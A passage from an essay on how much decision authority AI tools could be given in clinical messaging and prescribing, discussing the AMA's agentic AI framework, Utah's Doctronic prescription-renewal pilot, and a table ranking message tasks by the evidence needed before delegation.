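The last objection is that nobody is responsible for an AI's decisions. epocrates notes that payment, regulation and liability all still assume a supervising human. This objection is strong in 2026, but it is weaker as a claim about what is possible, because a company or clinic can agree to take responsibility for a tool's decisions, pay compensation for harm and name one person the patient can turn to.

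### Authority that a tool has to earn

The AMA's position has shifted during 2026. In June its delegates adopted policies on physician oversight, and Whyte said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) describes an August framework which states that doctors must remain central to care. But the framework also states that the aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

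On 13 October the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, explains why such systems raise the stakes: a wrong decision can harm a patient before any clinician has a chance to intervene. The framework doesn't forbid them to decide. Its central principle, which Kallur quotes in a summary for the National Law Review, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Authority and oversight can then change along with the evidence, the risk or the technology. The framework, which binds nobody, asks four questions:

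- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, and under what conditions and oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Providers should keep revisiting the questions about evidence and authority while the tool is in use. They should hold each party accountable according to its authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. These criteria are similar to the conditions for blame discussed earlier.

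This is a sensible middle position because it grants authority for specific functions, not to a whole system. Providers could let a tool confirm appointments but not interpret breathlessness, and could withdraw that permission after an update. The difficulty is deciding when the evidence justifies giving a tool authority. That evidence should be more rigorous where failure would have worse consequences, but on Kallur's account providers define what the AI may do. A practice that has already paid for a tool and built its rota around it isn't the best judge of whether the tool should keep its authority.

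### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that gives an AI system from the company Doctronic authority to renew existing prescriptions for long-term conditions. It runs under a 12-month agreement that relaxes the usual rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the US in which AI legally takes part in decisions about renewals.

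Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* sets out the steps. The system verifies who the patient is and that they are in Utah. A chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, missed doses, changes in health and other medicines. The system looks for warning signs and drug interactions and passes any problem to a clinician. If it finds none, it sends the prescription straight to the pharmacy, and the patient pays $4.

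The pilot is limited to 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive drugs, or change a treatment plan.

The system must also undergo full review at first, but accounts of this period differ. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) states that physicians review the output for the first 250 patients, while Dinsmore describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The difference is large, because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would give little more than one case per drug. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, a set of 250 would have about a 78% chance of containing none.

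The pilot is still less autonomous than its publicity suggests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot is in its first phase, in which doctors check the system's decisions. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 that would have gone to the pharmacy without their review.

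Not every disagreement is an error, let alone a dangerous one, and physicians also disagree with one another. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent review. The earlier evidence that impressed the state also came from Doctronic, in a study where the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99% of urgent-care telehealth cases (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Planning urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription, and the study would be weak evidence under the AMA's questions.

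Another open problem is whether the system should be required to have access to the patient's health record. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered making this a condition of the pilot and compared the system's information with what clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many clinicians renew prescriptions with little information.

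The invented thread shows how this could still go wrong. Suppose a similar tool handles the daughter's question about the repeat prescription (message 12) and works from the medication list, which still shows 40 mg of furosemide. Its rules don't let it change the treatment, so it renews 40 mg. But the clinic has already raised the dose to 80 mg, so the renewal halves it. Asking about new symptoms might protect the patient, if she mentions the breathlessness and the tool passes her to a clinician.

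### Which message tasks could come first

A task is a good candidate for delegation if its errors are cheap, visible and easy to reverse, and if the tool can hand over whatever it doesn't understand. Judged that way, the messages in the thread fall into a rough order:

| Task | What the tool could do alone | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments (messages 3 and 10) | Answer and rebook | How often it treats a message with clinical content as purely administrative |
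| Possible emergencies (11) | Move a message up the queue, never down | Missed urgent messages, and the effect on other patients' waits |
| Missing readings | Ask the patient for today's weight, on the clinic's standing instruction | Whether patients respond, and whether staff act on the answers |
| Repeat prescriptions (12) | Renew an unchanged drug and dose | Independent checks of several thousand renewals against the full record and recent messages |
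| Dose changes (7) | Adjust a dose within limits that a clinician has set | A randomised trial that measures patients' health |

Appointments are the first task to hand over to AI because a wrong booking rarely hurts anyone and the patient will usually notice it. The danger is in separating booking requests from clinical messages. A patient who asks to move her review "because I can't manage the stairs any more" has reported a symptom, and a tool that only rebooks her has made a clinical decision that nobody authorised. The clinic should therefore test the tool on messages that combine booking requests with symptoms, not just on simple requests.

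For possible emergencies, AI should have authority only to raise a message's priority, since a wrong "urgent" label does much less damage than a wrong "routine" one. To be given authority to lower a message's priority or close it, an AI would need to perform far better than any of the sorting tools described earlier did on the Medicaid messages.

Testing renewals requires a much larger sample than the pilot's first 250. To be 95% confident that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, a clinic would need to have about 3,000 renewals independently checked and find none dangerous. It should check the same number of clinicians' renewals to compare the tool with what patients get now. To avoid the temptation to explain each failure away, it would also have to decide in advance what would end the tool's authority, such as one serious injury, a rise in disagreements or a new version of the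 model.

Diabetes care already has a precedent for a tool that changes doses. In 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. A similar tool could adjust a diuretic according to the morning weight, but it would need its own trial, because too much diuretic can damage the kidneys and disturb potassium. The trial should compare the tool alone, clinicians alone and clinicians with the tool, and measure hospital admissions and deaths as well as weights. It should also include patients with old scales, to check that the tool prompts the nurse to weigh a patient before it doubles her dose because of a doubtful 3 kg gain.
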